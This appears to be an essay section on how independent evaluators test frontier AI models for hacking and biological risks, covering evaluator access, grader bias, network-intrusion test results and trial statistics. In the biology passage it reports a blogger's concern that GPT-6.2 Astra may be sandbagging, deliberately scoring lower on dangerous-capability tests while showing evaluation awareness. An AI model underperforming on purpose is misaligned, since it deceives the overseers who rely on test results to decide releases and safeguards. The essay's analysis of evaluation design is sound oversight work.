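Several recent proposals would standardize the conditions of testing and leave the tests themselves to more than one assessor. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier developer to host several evaluation organizations for the most important risks. The evaluators would keep editorial control, get the same access as senior staff doing comparable work, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Companies would also encourage them to publish their disagreements with one another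 and with the company.

This is close to the arrangement in which developers publish all three results. Many of the signatories work for organizations that would carry out the evaluations, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the conditions they ask for would also make their own work easier to check.

Six companies signed a less demanding accord at the White House later that month. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A single evaluator would satisfy that pledge, and nothing NPR describes prevents a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

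There may not be enough evaluators for the more ambitious version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, often focused on particular risks, along with a few government agencies. A developer that wants three independent assessments of biological risk may struggle to find them. The paper's goal is a mature system in which some public and private evaluators specialize in narrow risks and others assess whole companies.

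Assessors can also standardize some parts of a single test and vary others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises assessors comparing models to always score the outputs with the same criteria and graders. It allows them to prompt each model differently if they want to know what it can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

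Using the same grader for every assessment makes sense for comparing models, but a flaw in that grader can affect all the results. *FUSE* (2026), a testing framework for chemical, biological and hacking risks, found a 7.9-point offset in the harm scores of GPT models when another GPT model graded them. The Network recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and a common standard could require this check.

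### Hacking tests

Automated hacking tests are quick to run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. It reports that in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Such a success is hard to dispute because the model either completes the attack or doesn't. But UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the same tests, so their report counts as one opinion.

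The tests also quickly become too easy. UK AISI and CAISI note that four closed models had already solved the same network. The UK institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, solved every run it finished. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no planted route for an attacker and that the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

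A solved network still correctly signals danger, but Zero Energy can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. For hacking, then, the deciding question is how fast new tests arrive. Five institutes that each took five months to build a network, starting a month apart, could together supply a new one every month. Their designs would also be less likely to share a flaw than five networks from one team. The institutes would need common software and reporting rules so that they could run each other's networks, but they wouldn't need a permanent common test.

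Automatic consequences for an alarm also make sense here. A model that can take over a realistic network without help needs safeguards, whatever a reviewer thinks of its other scores.

### Biological tests

Low scores are harder to interpret in biology. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that results fell slightly on the biological tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level, while the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He worries about sandbagging, but chance or a change in how often the model refuses could also explain the results. In the models that *FUSE* tested, up to 78.6% of requests returned empty responses, apparently because the provider had silently filtered them.

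Lack of independence between tests is the main problem in biology. A second written exam, like the first, cannot measure laboratory skill, so in the illustrative model the two together still miss 11% of dangerous AI models. Replacing the second exam with a laboratory trial that missed 20% on its own but shared none of the first exam's flaws would reduce this to 4%.

A small trial isn't that reliable, however. The Cambridge trial with novices had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a trial detected dangerous models only that often, the exam and the trial together would miss about 13% of them (0.2 × 0.64), slightly more than two written exams would. Pooling four such trials would raise the chance of detection to nearly 80% and bring the share missed back to about 4%, but only if the trials followed a common procedure. Biology therefore gains more than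 hacking from standardizing how people run slow, expensive tests.

The written questions are too dangerous to publish and too expensive to replace every month. A shared, secret set of questions still makes sense as an initial warning, if independent auditors check the answers and nobody treats a low score as permission to release a model.

Four trials would cost about $7.6 million at METR's estimate and would probably finish after the model's release. The decision to release an open model, which can't be withdrawn afterward, therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, so a lower score should be enough to raise concern.
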